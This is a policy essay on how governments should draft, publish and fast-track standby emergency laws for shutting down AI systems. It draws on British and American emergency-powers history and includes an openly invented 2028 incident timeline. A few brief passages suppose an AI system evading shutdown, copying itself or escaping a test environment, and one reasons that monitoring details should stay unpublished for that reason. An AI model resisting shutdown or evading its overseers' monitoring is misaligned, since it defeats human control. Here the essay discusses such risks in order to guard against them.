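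A House of Lords committee had asked for much the same in 2021. In the UK Government's *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee's report on COVID-19*, ministers said only that they would "always endeavour" to provide opportunities to examine such drafts. They added that any new primary legislation for emergencies would receive parliamentary scrutiny, as every bill does, even one passed in a day. The committee was still pressing the point in a June 2022 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19 and the Use and Scrutiny of Emergency Powers* (2022).

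The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers also wants governments to publish any bill they draft for a future health threat and to consult the people it would affect. Officials were drafting the All Pandemic Hazards Bill in 2026, and their handling of it will show how hard ministers try to do both.

A bill that officials wrote in secret is still lawful once a legislature passes it, but critics object that members had no fair chance to understand or change what they approved. Secrecy matters more for a template order, because officials can use one without a vote, and the public may not learn that it exists until somebody receives an order.

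### Orders waiting for the president's signature

Since the 1950s, American officials have kept a secret set of draft executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress that a president can sign as soon as a particular emergency occurs. They are called Presidential Emergency Action Documents. Dwight Eisenhower's administration wrote the first ones in case of a nuclear attack, and later administrations added others for events that would stop government from working normally. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for more openness about the documents, nobody has ever declassified or leaked one.

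Other government papers show some of what past versions contained. Those versions authorised officials to detain "dangerous persons", suspended habeas corpus (the right to have a court review a detention), allowed searches under a general warrant and permitted censorship of the news. One suspended production of the Federal Register, the government's daily publication of rules and orders. The public doesn't know how much of this remains in the current set.

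The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) draws on more than 500 pages from George W. Bush's presidential library, which withheld another 6,000. Officials reviewed the president's secret emergency documents in 2004, 2006 and 2008. They added eight, bringing the total to 56, and it was still 56 in 2017. The library's *Binder* (2022) lists some of the withheld papers. Most are draft executive orders, each with a summary and comments, but one entry is a presidential message with a joint resolution, which Congress passes in much the same way as a bill. The secret file therefore seems to have contained a standby bill as well as template orders.

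Officials kept the documents current while keeping them secret. In June 2008, Justice Department lawyers were revising one in light of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center concludes that the opinion was *Boumediene v. Bush*, which gave prisoners at Guantánamo Bay the right to challenge their detention in court. But only people who worked for the president could judge whether the new version complied with the ruling.

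Some of the documents may already apply to AI. Three that the Bush administration added concern section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets a president shut down or take over facilities for "wire communication" during a war or the threat of one. An official described the power as "very broad" in a handwritten note, and the Brennan Center warns that a president might apply it to the internet. If the power extends that far, the United States could already have a template order for cutting off an AI service, and the company that runs the service would have no way of knowing.

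American law requires the executive to tell at least some members of Congress about covert operations, but not about these documents, and the Brennan Center found no evidence that any committee has seen them. The Democratic senator Ed Markey proposed a disclosure duty in his REIGN Act, and the US Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), a bill from the Republican Rand Paul, contains a detailed version. The president would have to send one committee in each chamber every new or revised document within three days of approving it, and all existing ones within 15 days. The senior member from each party on those committees and some of their staff would receive security clearance. The bill would also repeal the president's wartime powers under section 706. Congress did not pass it, but the disclosure duty came before the US Senate (2025) again the following year.

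Even this duty might not cover a template for an AI emergency. Paul's definition includes even unwritten plans, but it focuses on presidential decisions and on documents that take effect when a president declares an emergency. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 requires neither a presidential decision nor a declared emergency. If the Commerce Department kept a blank version of that letter on file, it could probably argue that Congress had no right to see it.

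### Fifteen years of drafting and one evening of debate

Britain prepared its emergency law for the Second World War in secret. The National Archives' *Committee of Imperial Defence* traces the work to a War Emergency Legislation Committee that began in 1924, and two later committees continued it until 1939. Officials drafted both the bill and the regulations that ministers would make under it.

Early in 1939, British officials divided their draft defence regulations into two codes. Ministers could introduce Code A while the country was still at peace. Code B was harsher and included detention without trial. To avoid revealing that a second code existed, officials numbered Code A without gaps, so they later had to insert the detention rule as Regulation 18B, after a rule about the movement of aircraft.

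Parliament debated the Emergency Powers (Defence) Bill on the evening of 24 August 1939. According to Hansard (1939), the official record of parliamentary debates, the Home Secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, opened the main debate at 6.45, and the bill was law soon after ten. Hoare recalled that in 1914 his predecessor had asked for similar powers with no draft, only half a sheet of notes. Members in 1939 had a full text but no time to change it. The Liberal MP Kingsley Griffith said that his party would have proposed amendments if it had had longer to examine the bill, but that it had to accept Hoare's assurances instead.

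Griffith found what looked like a mistake. The bill allowed regulations for public safety, defence, public order "and" the conduct of the war, which he thought might require each regulation to serve all of these purposes. He suggested "or", but the Act kept "and". The wording probably did no harm, since a wartime court was unlikely to read it so strictly. Still, in one evening an outsider had spotted a possible flaw that officials had either missed or accepted over many years. Another member wanted the Act to expire after two months so that the House could examine it properly in the meantime. Hansard records that Hoare refused and kept the limit at twelve months.

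Hoare had discussed the bill privately with some people outside government. Opposition leaders asked for the twelve-month limit. Representatives of the Trades Union Congress, whom he met the day before the debate, feared that ministers would use the powers in labour disputes, and he promised that they would not. These conversations changed more than the public debate did, perhaps because Hoare wanted the bill to pass that night without resistance.

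He told the House that there would be "no secrecy" about the regulations and that he did not plan to issue many of them at once. The government made the first 104 the next day, a total from a press report kept by the Comms Museum (1939). Code B followed on 1 September.

Once MPs could read the regulations, they objected. In the debate of 31 October, recorded in Hansard's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act, 1939*, the Liberal MP Dingle Foot asked the House to cancel the whole order that had introduced Code B. He criticised detention without trial and a rule against influencing public opinion in ways that might harm the war effort. During the First World War, members of all parties had agreed to limit an offence of causing "disaffection" to disaffection towards the King. Foot found that the 1939 version left out this limit, and he feared that it might cover a complaint about wages.

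The critics withdrew their motion in return for talks, which led to some changes. Regulation 18B had let the Home Secretary detain people if he was "satisfied" that this was necessary, and the new wording required "reasonable cause to believe" it. The new wording achieved little, because in *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941) Britain's highest court ruled that judges could ask whether the Home Secretary really held the belief but not whether he had good grounds for it. By then the government had used 18B to detain more than a thousand people.

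Officials used the same method again after the war. They drafted another Emergency Powers (Defence) Bill in 1948 and kept it under review alongside the War Book, according to The National Archives' *Cabinet Office*.

### What changed when Britain published a draft

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 began as a draft bill that the government made public in June 2003. A joint committee of MPs and peers took evidence on it and reported that November. Examining a draft before ministers introduce it as a bill is called pre-legislative scrutiny. The Lords committee later called the process "a clear model" for emergency drafts.

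Mazarelo's *Emergency Legislation in the United Kingdom* (2010) argues that the number of amendments is a poor measure of scrutiny, because a government with a large majority can defeat most of them. A better measure is whether the changes affected the substance of the law, and some changes made after the 2003 draft did.

The draft's definition of an emergency included a serious threat to political, administrative or economic stability. Critics feared that a government could use this wording against a strike or a protest movement, and ministers removed it. The draft would also have treated emergency regulations as Acts of Parliament under human rights law. British courts can declare that an Act breaches human rights but cannot strike it down, so ministers could have made regulations by signature that courts could not strike down on human rights grounds. Ministers dropped that clause too.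 The final Act also forbids ministers to use emergency regulations to amend the Human Rights Act, but the government refused to protect a longer list of constitutional statutes that the committee had suggested.

These changes would have been much harder to win in a single evening. The definition of an emergency determines when the whole law applies, and few members would have understood the effect of the human rights clause without lawyers to explain it.

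Ministers then chose not to use the Act against COVID-19, partly because of its safeguards. They could avoid those safeguards because Parliament had left an easier route open under the 1984 public health law. A defender of secrecy could say that public scrutiny made the Act too awkward to use, but if a legislature examines one emergency power in public and leaves a looser one available, officials will tend to choose the looser one.

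### Would publication help companies and attackers?

A company could study a published draft and plan how to avoid its restrictions. If the draft covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, a developer could plan a training run that cost $95 million. It could also publish a model's weights before the bill passed, so that a later shutdown order would achieve little.

Secrecy would delay companies' attempts to avoid the threshold but not prevent them, because the definition becomes public when a member introduces the bill. Companies can also find similar thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act and in state laws. A secret threshold would also prevent companies that want to comply from preparing for it. Drafters would do better to write a trigger that is hard to avoid, such as one based on what a model can do. They could also borrow from tax law and let officials disregard an arrangement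 whose main purpose is to escape the statute.

Attackers would learn less from a bill than companies would. Someone planning to use a model against a water supply has little reason to care which definition the model meets. It would be much more useful to know how long officials take to confirm an incident, who can sign an order at night, and how a company checks that the order is genuine, but those details don't have to be in a statute. If the statute contained a damage threshold, a careful criminal might try to stay below it, which would at least limit the damage.

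Developers train their models on public text, so if a draft is published, later models would probably have information about when officials could shut them down. In a loss-of-control emergency, a system trying to avoid shutdown could use that information. Any enacted law would carry the same risk, though, and such a system would gain far more from details of how its operator monitors it. That is a good reason to keep monitoring methods out of the published text.

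### Would publication cause alarm?

In 2008, US Treasury officials feared that asking Congress for emergency powers could bring on the financial collapse they wanted to prevent. Their fear was reasonable, because people who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can make it fail. A dangerous AI model, by contrast, does not become more dangerous when people read a bill about it. Publishing a draft could still harm any company it named, since customers might leave and investors might sell their shares, but the drafters can avoid this by not naming companies.

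By December 2026, legislators and campaigners had published several texts that would let governments shut down AI systems, apparently without causing panic. Secrecy can itself cause alarm, because people who know that secret orders exist but cannot read them have to guess what they contain, and some will guess badly. Vice's *Emergency Action Documents Show How the White House Plans for Apocalypse* reported on the same records as the Brennan Center, under a headline more frightening than the text of most bills.

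The timing of publication matters more than publication itself. If a government released a shutdown bill on the first day of a suspicious power cut, people might reasonably conclude that AI had caused the power cut. They would learn nothing new from a bill that had been on a public website for two years. Hoare even thought openness would strengthen Britain's position, because passing the 1939 bill quickly would show other countries that Britain was ready for any emergency.

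### Would officials plan less honestly?

The need for candor is a better argument for secrecy than the fear of alarming the public. Officials who plan for an AI emergency need to write down which companies' shutdown controls they distrust, which hospitals would struggle without a particular model, and where their own department is likely to fail. If they expected those notes to become public, they would probably write something vaguer. Companies would also reveal less about their weaknesses.

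But these are working papers, and a government can publish a bill without publishing the advice behind it, as British ministers normally do. Some loss of freedom is useful when writing the final text, because officials who know that critics will read a clause are less likely to include a power they could not defend in public, such as the censorship and mass detention in the old presidential documents.

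An official may also want to include a measure that sounds outrageous but might be necessary, such as cutting a whole region off from the internet to stop a system from copying itself. If the draft is public, the safest course for the official is to leave the measure out, and then it won't be ready in a crisis. Drafters can analyse extreme measures in private and ask the legislature for them, in general terms, only if the analysis supports them. If officials cannot persuade even a closed committee that a measure might be needed, they probably shouldn't have it ready to sign.

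### What openness would achieve for AI

Outsiders are more likely to find mistakes in an AI draft than in a draft about influenza, because health departments employ many of the people who understand epidemics, while most people who understand leading AI models work for companies, universities or independent testing organisations. Anyone can find the loophole for technical defects in the AI Kill Switch Act, because the House has published the text. Anthropic meant to keep its draft bill confidential, and did not promise to change parts of it until Politico had published it.

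Publishing a draft does not guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. ControlAI's superintelligence bill went online with incorrect cross-references, and a government that puts a draft on a website in August may get little response. The 2003 process worked better because a committee had a duty to examine the draft, the power to call witnesses and a deadline for its report.

Openness could also make people more willing to accept an emergency order, though the historical evidence for this is only moderate. Mazarelo notes that the British population generally accepted very broad powers in both world wars, even though Parliament had passed them in haste. The danger was obvious in those wars, but in an AI emergency a company may deny that its model did anything wrong, and many people may suspect that officials have another motive. Emil Michael's comments on the June export controls invited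 that suspicion. If officials could point to a text they had published two years before the dispute, nobody could plausibly say they wrote it to punish that company.

The main drawback of openness is that opponents get more time to organise. AI companies can afford to lobby against a public draft every year until it is harmless, whereas a bill that first appears during a crisis gives them only a few days. The objection is serious, and ministers in 1939 faced no industry as rich or as well connected. But drafters of an AI bill need technical advice, so they would almost certainly show a secret draft to some of the companies. Smaller competitors, customers, civil liberties groups and most legislators are the most likely to be excluded. Companies may weaken a public draft too, but their critics can at least see the change and argue against it.

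### Keeping only part of the draft secret

A government could publish the bill and put operational details in a confidential annex. The public text would state who may issue an order, what triggers it, what officials can require, how a company appeals and when the order expires. The annex could contain emergency phone numbers, ways to check that an order is genuine, monitoring techniques and known weaknesses in particular companies' controls. ControlAI's bill handles its contingency plans similarly.

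Deciding what belongs in the annex is difficult. Officials will be tempted to move anything embarrassing into it, and a company could be bound by a rule it had never been able to read. The bill should therefore state that nothing in the annex can create a duty or an offence, or widen a power. The trigger should stay in the public text, even if a few companies try to avoid it, because it determines when the government may act.

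*Confidential committee review* suits material that the government cannot publish. Paul's bill would give such documents to the senior members of both parties, so the president's opponents would see them too. However, members could not tell the public if they found an unlawful clause. They would receive each document only after the president had approved it, and the president could ignore their objections. In 1939 opposition leaders had more influence because Hoare needed their cooperation that evening. A committee reviewing an AI annex would need similar power over the government. For example, a rule could bar officials from using the annex until the committee has approved it, or let the committee refer a disputed clause to a court sitting in private.

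The members would also need technical help. A legislator with security clearance may still be unable to judge whether a procedure for suspending a model would destroy the evidence that investigators need. Paul is right to include staff, and for AI at least one of them should be an engineer who doesn't work for a company the order could affect.

*Automatic disclosure on use* would require officials to publish an order when they issue it, or within a day or so if immediate publication would help an attacker. The REPUBLIC Act would apply a version of this rule to all national emergencies, requiring the president to publish the declaration in the Federal Register and specify which statutes the government intended to use before anyone could use them. In June 2026, such a rule would have spared lawyers four days of guessing about the legal basis of the Commerce letter. The rule would need protection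 from the orders it covers, since one of the old presidential documents would have shut down the Federal Register.

If officials disclose a draft only when they use it, the public sees it too late to improve the wording and never sees the drafts that go unused. A government could set a date for releasing old versions of those unused drafts. This would be less risky for AI than for most emergencies. A contingency plan for nuclear war may remain sensitive for decades, but an AI draft that refers to the models and monitoring tools of 2026 will probably be of little use to an attacker by 2029.

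For a standby bill, the best of these arrangements is to publish the text with a confidential annex, provided a committee can see the annex. Members will have to vote on the bill, so they need time to understand it. For a template order under an existing statute, officials could publish the blank form in advance and the completed order when they serve it. The blank form would reveal little beyond what is already in the statute, and critics could challenge its legal basis before a company had to obey an order.

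## How can a legislature act fast without passing an obsolete text?

Even if members have had two years to read a published standby bill, they still have to vote on it during the crisis, and the fastest vote is much slower than software. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The fastest statutes take about a day to pass, nearly 2,500 times as long.

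The comparison slightly overstates the company's speed, because the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to act. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they pause the run. So an hour could pass before the 35 seconds begin. The system also covers only OpenAI's own research computers, so it could not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

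Governments can act within hours under powers they already have, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. A new statute takes longer to pass, so the first hours of a crisis have to be handled through standing emergency powers and by companies themselves. The statute can only govern the days and weeks that follow, when a company may want to restart a model that officials still distrust, a datacentre owner may refuse to cooperate without a legal order, and customers will want to know how long the restrictions will last and how to challenge them. A standby bill that offers little beyond an instant shutdown will probably become law too late to be useful.

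### Two laws passed in a hurry

On 8 April 2014, the European Union's highest court struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. British police relied on those records. Ministers waited three months, then announced an emergency bill on 10 July. The Commons took it through every stage on 15 July, and the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act became law on 17 July.

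Ministers had the text they wanted, but it kept much of the system the court had just condemned. Two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged it. Exactly a year after the Act passed, the High Court ruled its main provisions unlawful because they did not limit access to the records to serious crime or require an independent body to approve each request. The government appealed, and the Court of Appeal did not settle the case until January 2018, thirteen months after the Act expired.

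Similarly, officials could store a standby bill, miss a court ruling that undermines it, and then ask members to pass it in three days. The 2014 Act also let ministers serve interception warrants on companies abroad, which was unrelated to the ruling that created the urgency.

Eleven years later, Parliament moved faster still. Jingye, the Chinese owner of British Steel, planned to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, and ministers recalled Parliament for Saturday 12 April 2025. It was the first Saturday recall since the Falklands war in 1982, as Ghazi recounts in *Anything but Ironclad*. The government published its bill less than two hours before the debates began. The Commons spent under three hours on it and the Lords under four, and the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act became law that day without amendment. The five-page Act let ministers tell a steel company how to use its assets,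 and take control of them if the company disobeyed.

The Act achieved its immediate aim of keeping the furnaces lit, but Parliament voted before it had seen a detailed analysis of the Act's powers or costs. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines the powers that bills give to ministers, published its report on 7 May, almost four weeks after the vote. The government's assessment of the Act's costs and benefits came out on 22 January 2026, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026). By February the government had spent about £370 million on items such as raw materials and wages, according to a ministerial update in Parallel Parliament (2026).

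The Lords found problems in the few hours they had. In the debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Baroness Freeman worried that the bill's wording might require the Secretary of State to be present when officials entered a steelworks. The minister assured her that officials could act in the Secretary of State's name. Lord Moylan asked who would use the force that the bill allowed. The minister replied that officials or their agents could use lawful force to get in and that the police would judge for themselves whether to help. The answer did not satisfy everyone. An AI bill that lets officials enter a datacentre raises the same question, and also the question of who will know which machines to switch off. Drafters could easily settle both before a crisis.

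Baroness Coffey guessed that the drafters had covered the whole steel industry because naming British Steel would have created a hybrid bill, one that treats a particular company differently from others of its kind. Parliament handles hybrid bills slowly because the people affected may petition against them. An emergency AI bill that named one developer could face the same delay, but a bill that covered the whole industry would subject every other company in it to powers that nobody meant for them.

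### What ministers should have to answer

Britain already has a list of questions for these occasions. In House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), a cross-party group of peers reviewed more than 30 bills that Parliament had hurried through over about 20 years. Most had passed the Commons in a day. The committee accepted that Parliament sometimes has to move fast, but wanted the minister to make a statement to the Lords answering eight questions:

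- Why does the bill need a fast track?
- What justifies the fast track for each separate part of the bill?
- What has the government done to give Parliament as much time as possible?
- How far have outside groups had a chance to influence the policy?
- Does the bill have a sunset clause and, if not, why not?
- Does it provide for a proper review after it becomes law and, if not, why not?
- Has anyone checked whether existing law would be enough?
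- Have the relevant parliamentary committees had a chance to examine the bill?

The UK government agreed in January 2010 to justify fast-tracking both in a statement and in the notes that accompany a bill, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee welcomes adoption of recommendations* (2010). By 2025 the list of questions for the government to answer had grown to 14, but Baroness Laing, a member of the committee, complained that the notes to the steel bill confirmed it had no sunset clause and no planned review without explaining why (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Laing of Elderslie contributions* (2025)).

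The committee has some leverage. A standing order of the Lords forbids the House to take more than one stage of a bill in a day, so ministers who want to move faster must ask peers to suspend it, and the committee can advise them to refuse. But the Leader of the Lords told the 2009 inquiry that such motions usually just go through. The committee also considered a formal certificate of urgency, which witnesses compared to the declaration that a bill complies with human rights law. It decided against the certificate after several witnesses said that ministers signed those declarations without giving reasons.

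Officials with a standby bill could answer many of the questions about it before a crisis. They would know which groups had commented on the published draft, which committee had examined it and why existing law fell short. In a crisis, they would mostly have to explain the urgency and justify each part they had kept. For an AI bill, they should also be asked when somebody last compared its definitions with the systems people are using.

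### How the usual safeguards fail

Sunset clauses are meant to protect against hurried mistakes, and the committee wanted a presumption in favour of them, but repeated renewals can keep temporary powers in force for decades. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament renewed it, then passed and renewed similar Acts, and the powers lasted until 2001. At each renewal, members could only keep or drop the powers as a whole, and few wanted to be blamed for the next bombing.

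Ministers often resist even an expiry date. The steel minister said a fixed date would create uncertainty for workers, and that the speed of drafting and the unpredictable situation made a time limit inappropriate. The first argument deserves some weight, since a hospital that depends on a suspended model also needs to know whether it can use it again. The second is odd, because a rushed text needs an expiry date more than a careful one does. A legislature can also add one under time pressure. In the first months of COVID-19, Western Australia's parliament put sunset clauses into most of its emergency bills while Australia's federal parliament did not, although both had very little time.

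An expiry date also limits how obsolete an AI law can become. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI can handle would grow only about 1.5-fold in two months, and a badly fitting definition will do less harm if it lapses by then. But routine renewal would keep the old definition in force, so drafters could require each renewal to have a technical certificate, signed that week, confirming that the definition still covers the right systems.

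The standard check on urgent regulations is later approval. Ministers make rules that take effect at once, and Parliament votes on them within a fixed period. The Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers wants Parliament to vote within 14 days and the rules to expire after two months. It also wants the government to give Parliament an evaluation of the rules' effects before renewing them in much the same form.

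These limits are sensible, but members vote after the rules are already in force, and the Commission observes that oversight gets less political attention by then. Members can normally accept or reject British regulations but not amend them, so a member who objects to one rule might have to reject them all.

The Commission's 14-day rule would leave a larger gap if drafters copied it word for word for AI. It would cover regulations but miss an order to suspend a model, which would probably be a direction, an instruction to one company. The rule therefore has to mention directions too. British ministers can issue them without any vote unless the parent Act requires one. Two Lords committees have called such directions disguised legislation, and Ghazi points out that the Steel Act makes it a crime to disobey one.

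*Reporting duties* are easier for a minister to concede. The steel minister promised an update every four sitting weeks and a full debate within six months, and the peers withdrew their amendments in return. Neither promise went into the Act. The Lords held their debate on 23 October 2025, eleven days late and with the powers still in force. Lord Hunt, who had proposed the sunset clause, regretted that the Commons was not having one (Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025)). A report cannot stop anything by itself, so members who are unhappy with what they read need a vote that can end the power.

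Baroness Coffey tried to put a reporting duty into the bill. She had almost no time to write it, so she "literally lifted" the wording from the Coronavirus Act and adjusted it. Members who want safeguards will use whatever text they can find, just as ministers do, so it helps if the standby bill already contains good safeguards.

A *promised second bill* lets members accept a bad text now because they expect a better one later. In both British cases the second bill did follow. The 2014 Act was due to expire at the end of 2016, which pushed the government to get the Investigatory Powers Act passed a month before then, after two years of reviews and committee hearings. But the new Act was much wider, and in April 2018 the High Court found that its rules on keeping records had two of the faults the court had condemned in the 2014 Act.

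The steel Act had no such date, yet its successor came sooner. In May 2026 ministers said they would repeal the Act because it was temporary and "increasingly unsustainable", according to a summary of their letter by Beyond the Vote (2026). The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act followed in July (AJ Bell's *British Steel could be nationalised within days; royal assent granted* (2026)). Failed talks with Jingye and the mounting bill probably contributed more to the change than anything said in the Lords. Peers had a few months this time instead of four hours, and they won a sunset clause, which they could not get before. The clause ends the power to take over steel firms after two years, as AJ Bell's *Legislation to nationalise steel in UK clears House of Lords* reports, and ministers can extend the power by only two years at a time.

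### An invented incident, from first report to Royal Assent

The incident, the standby bill and all the figures in the following example are made up. Suppose that in 2028 Britain has a 40-page standby bill, which the government published two years earlier and has kept up to date. Its five parts cover reporting and evidence, suspension of hosted models, orders to datacentres, limits on training new models, and procedure. The government has a majority and Parliament is sitting. Existing law includes some powers to suspend hosted models, but none over datacentres.

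| Time | Event | What the response relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 06:10 | A water company reports that an AI agent is changing the chlorine dose at three treatment works | Staff switch to manual control |
| Tuesday 06:50 | The developer cuts off the agent, first for that customer and then for everyone | The developer's own shutdown control |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The attack resumes at two other water companies, now using a downloaded model on rented servers in Britain | Police warrants and requests to hosting companies |
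| Tuesday 19:00 | Two hosting companies cut off the servers; a third says its contracts forbid this without a legal order | No adequate power |
| Wednesday 09:00 | Officials begin to adapt the standby bill | |
| Wednesday 18:00 | The government publishes the bill and a comparison with the stored draft | |
| Thursday 11:00 | The Commons begins its debate | |
| Thursday 22:30 | Royal Assent | |
| Friday 00:30 | The third hosting company receives an order | The new Act |

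The Act arrives 64 hours after the first report. The most dangerous moment came on Tuesday morning, when a few engineers dealt with it by hand. The Act adds a way to compel the third hosting company, and rules for the weeks when the attack might move to other servers.

On Wednesday morning, government lawyers check the facts against the trigger. They list each element of the trigger on the left of a page and, on the right, the evidence for it and the name of the person who vouches for that evidence. Nobody yet knows whether a human is directing the agent, but the stored trigger requires only that an AI system is causing, or is about to cause, serious damage to an essential service. If it had required a loss of control, the lawyers would have had to guess whether one had occurred or rewrite the most contested sentence in the bill that morning.

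Next the bill team removes what the event does not require. It deletes the part on training because no new model is involved. It keeps the part on hosted models because the developer wants to restore service on Friday and ministers want an independent test first. Another department asks for a clause on AI-assisted fraud, which it has wanted for years. The team refuses because it cannot justify fast-tracking that clause. When the team checks citations, it finds that a remaining clause still refers to a definition in the deleted part.

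The bracketed values cause the most trouble. The datacentre part applies to models above "[10²⁶ operations, as of 1 January 2028]". But the model on the rented servers took about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the stored figure would exclude the one model everybody is worried about. The team could lower the figure to 10²⁵, or replace it with a description of models that operate other computer systems through long sequences of steps without a person's approval.

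Engineers at the government's AI Security Institute test all three versions against a list of 60 models in common use. The stored threshold covers 8 models, but not the one used in the attack. The lower threshold covers that model and 40 others, including a program that schedules hospital operations. The description in words covers 14, including the model used in the attack, though the engineers disagree about whether it covers two more. They recommend the description and sign a one-page certificate that lists the two disputed models and notes that nobody has tested modified copies. Because they sign it by name, MPs can ask them to explain it on Thursday morning.

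At six in the evening the government publishes the bill with a three-page comparison that lists every change to the stored draft, who asked for it and why. Members and outside groups who know the stored draft can spend the night on those three pages. By midnight, a lawyer for a small hosting company has noticed that the order applies only to servers that a company "rents out". Many datacentres also house machines that their customers own, which the order would not cover, so the attacker could move to one of those. Ministers accept an amendment the next day.

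Ministers would like the Act to last a year. Under the stored draft, each order lasts two weeks and the Act lasts two months, with one renewal if both Houses vote for it and the engineers issue a new certificate. Ministers would have to argue publicly for longer periods, because the change would appear in the comparison. The bill also protects the two hosting companies that cooperated on Tuesday from lawsuits by their customers, but only for what they did at the government's request in the 72 hours before Royal Assent. A company that had read this clause in the published draft might be more willing to help on the first day, but it can't rely on a clause that Parliament hasn't passed, which is a good reason to enact the protection in advance.

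The example makes several assumptions that favor the government. For instance, the engineers had a copy of the right model to test, but in a real attack they might spend the first week identifying it. The process would also be slower in the United States, where the Senate can usually pass a bill in a day only if no senator objects, and a single determined opponent can delay a vote for several days. American drafters should assume a gap of a week or more and put more into powers that are already law.

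### If members cannot meet

All of this assumes that members can reach the chamber and learn what they are voting on. An attack on phone networks or the power grid could prevent both. The Commission proposes recalling members by video in a pandemic, which works well when the danger is infection and the networks are sound. In a severe cyberattack, members could safely meet in person, but the video link might be down and the message calling them to London might never arrive.

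American states have thought about a similar problem. Thirty-five state constitutions contain some form of a continuity-of-government provision that the federal government circulated at the height of the Cold War. Under the typical wording, the legislature must arrange temporary successors for officials who are dead or missing. It may also depart from the constitution's ordinary requirements, such as where it must meet or how many members must attend, if following them would be impracticable or cause undue delay.

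The weak point of these provisions is again the trigger. Many apply to disasters caused by "enemy attack". A cyberattack by a foreign government might well qualify. It is much less clear that an attack by criminals would, and an AI system that had escaped from an American company's test environment is hard to describe as an enemy. Legislatures have rarely used the provisions, so courts have almost never had to interpret the phrase. In 2019, Washington State's voters widened their provision to include "catastrophic incidents", which would probably settle the matter there. Other states could do the same, but amending a constitution takes a year or more.

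This question matters more than it did in the 1960s because many states cut back their governors' emergency powers during COVID-19 and gave legislatures a larger say. Most states have relied on their governors in emergencies because a governor can act when legislators can't assemble. There were good reasons for the change, but a state that made it may now depend on a legislature that couldn't act during a blackout.

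Congress faces a similar difficulty, since the US Constitution requires a majority of each chamber to be present for a vote. In 2005 the House adopted a rule that lets it count a smaller number as a quorum after a catastrophe, but some lawyers doubt that a rule can do this.

Some of the remedies are easy to arrange. A legislature can set a place and time for members to gather if communications fail, so that nobody has to summon them. It can keep printed copies of the standby bill there, which would also guard against an attacker altering the electronic text. Temporary successors and a lower quorum need legal authority, which the legislature should obtain before any members are missing.

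None of this helps on the first day, when the only usable law is what the legislature has already enacted. An emergency power that lapses unless members approve it within 14 days could expire during the attack because they could not meet. The Commission would allow the Speaker, in an extreme case, to set aside the recall after consulting the party leaders, but ministers would then be acting without a vote until the disruption ended. A drafter could instead let the power be extended once, for another 14 days, if a judge confirms that the legislature cannot meet, and require a vote on the first day that it can.
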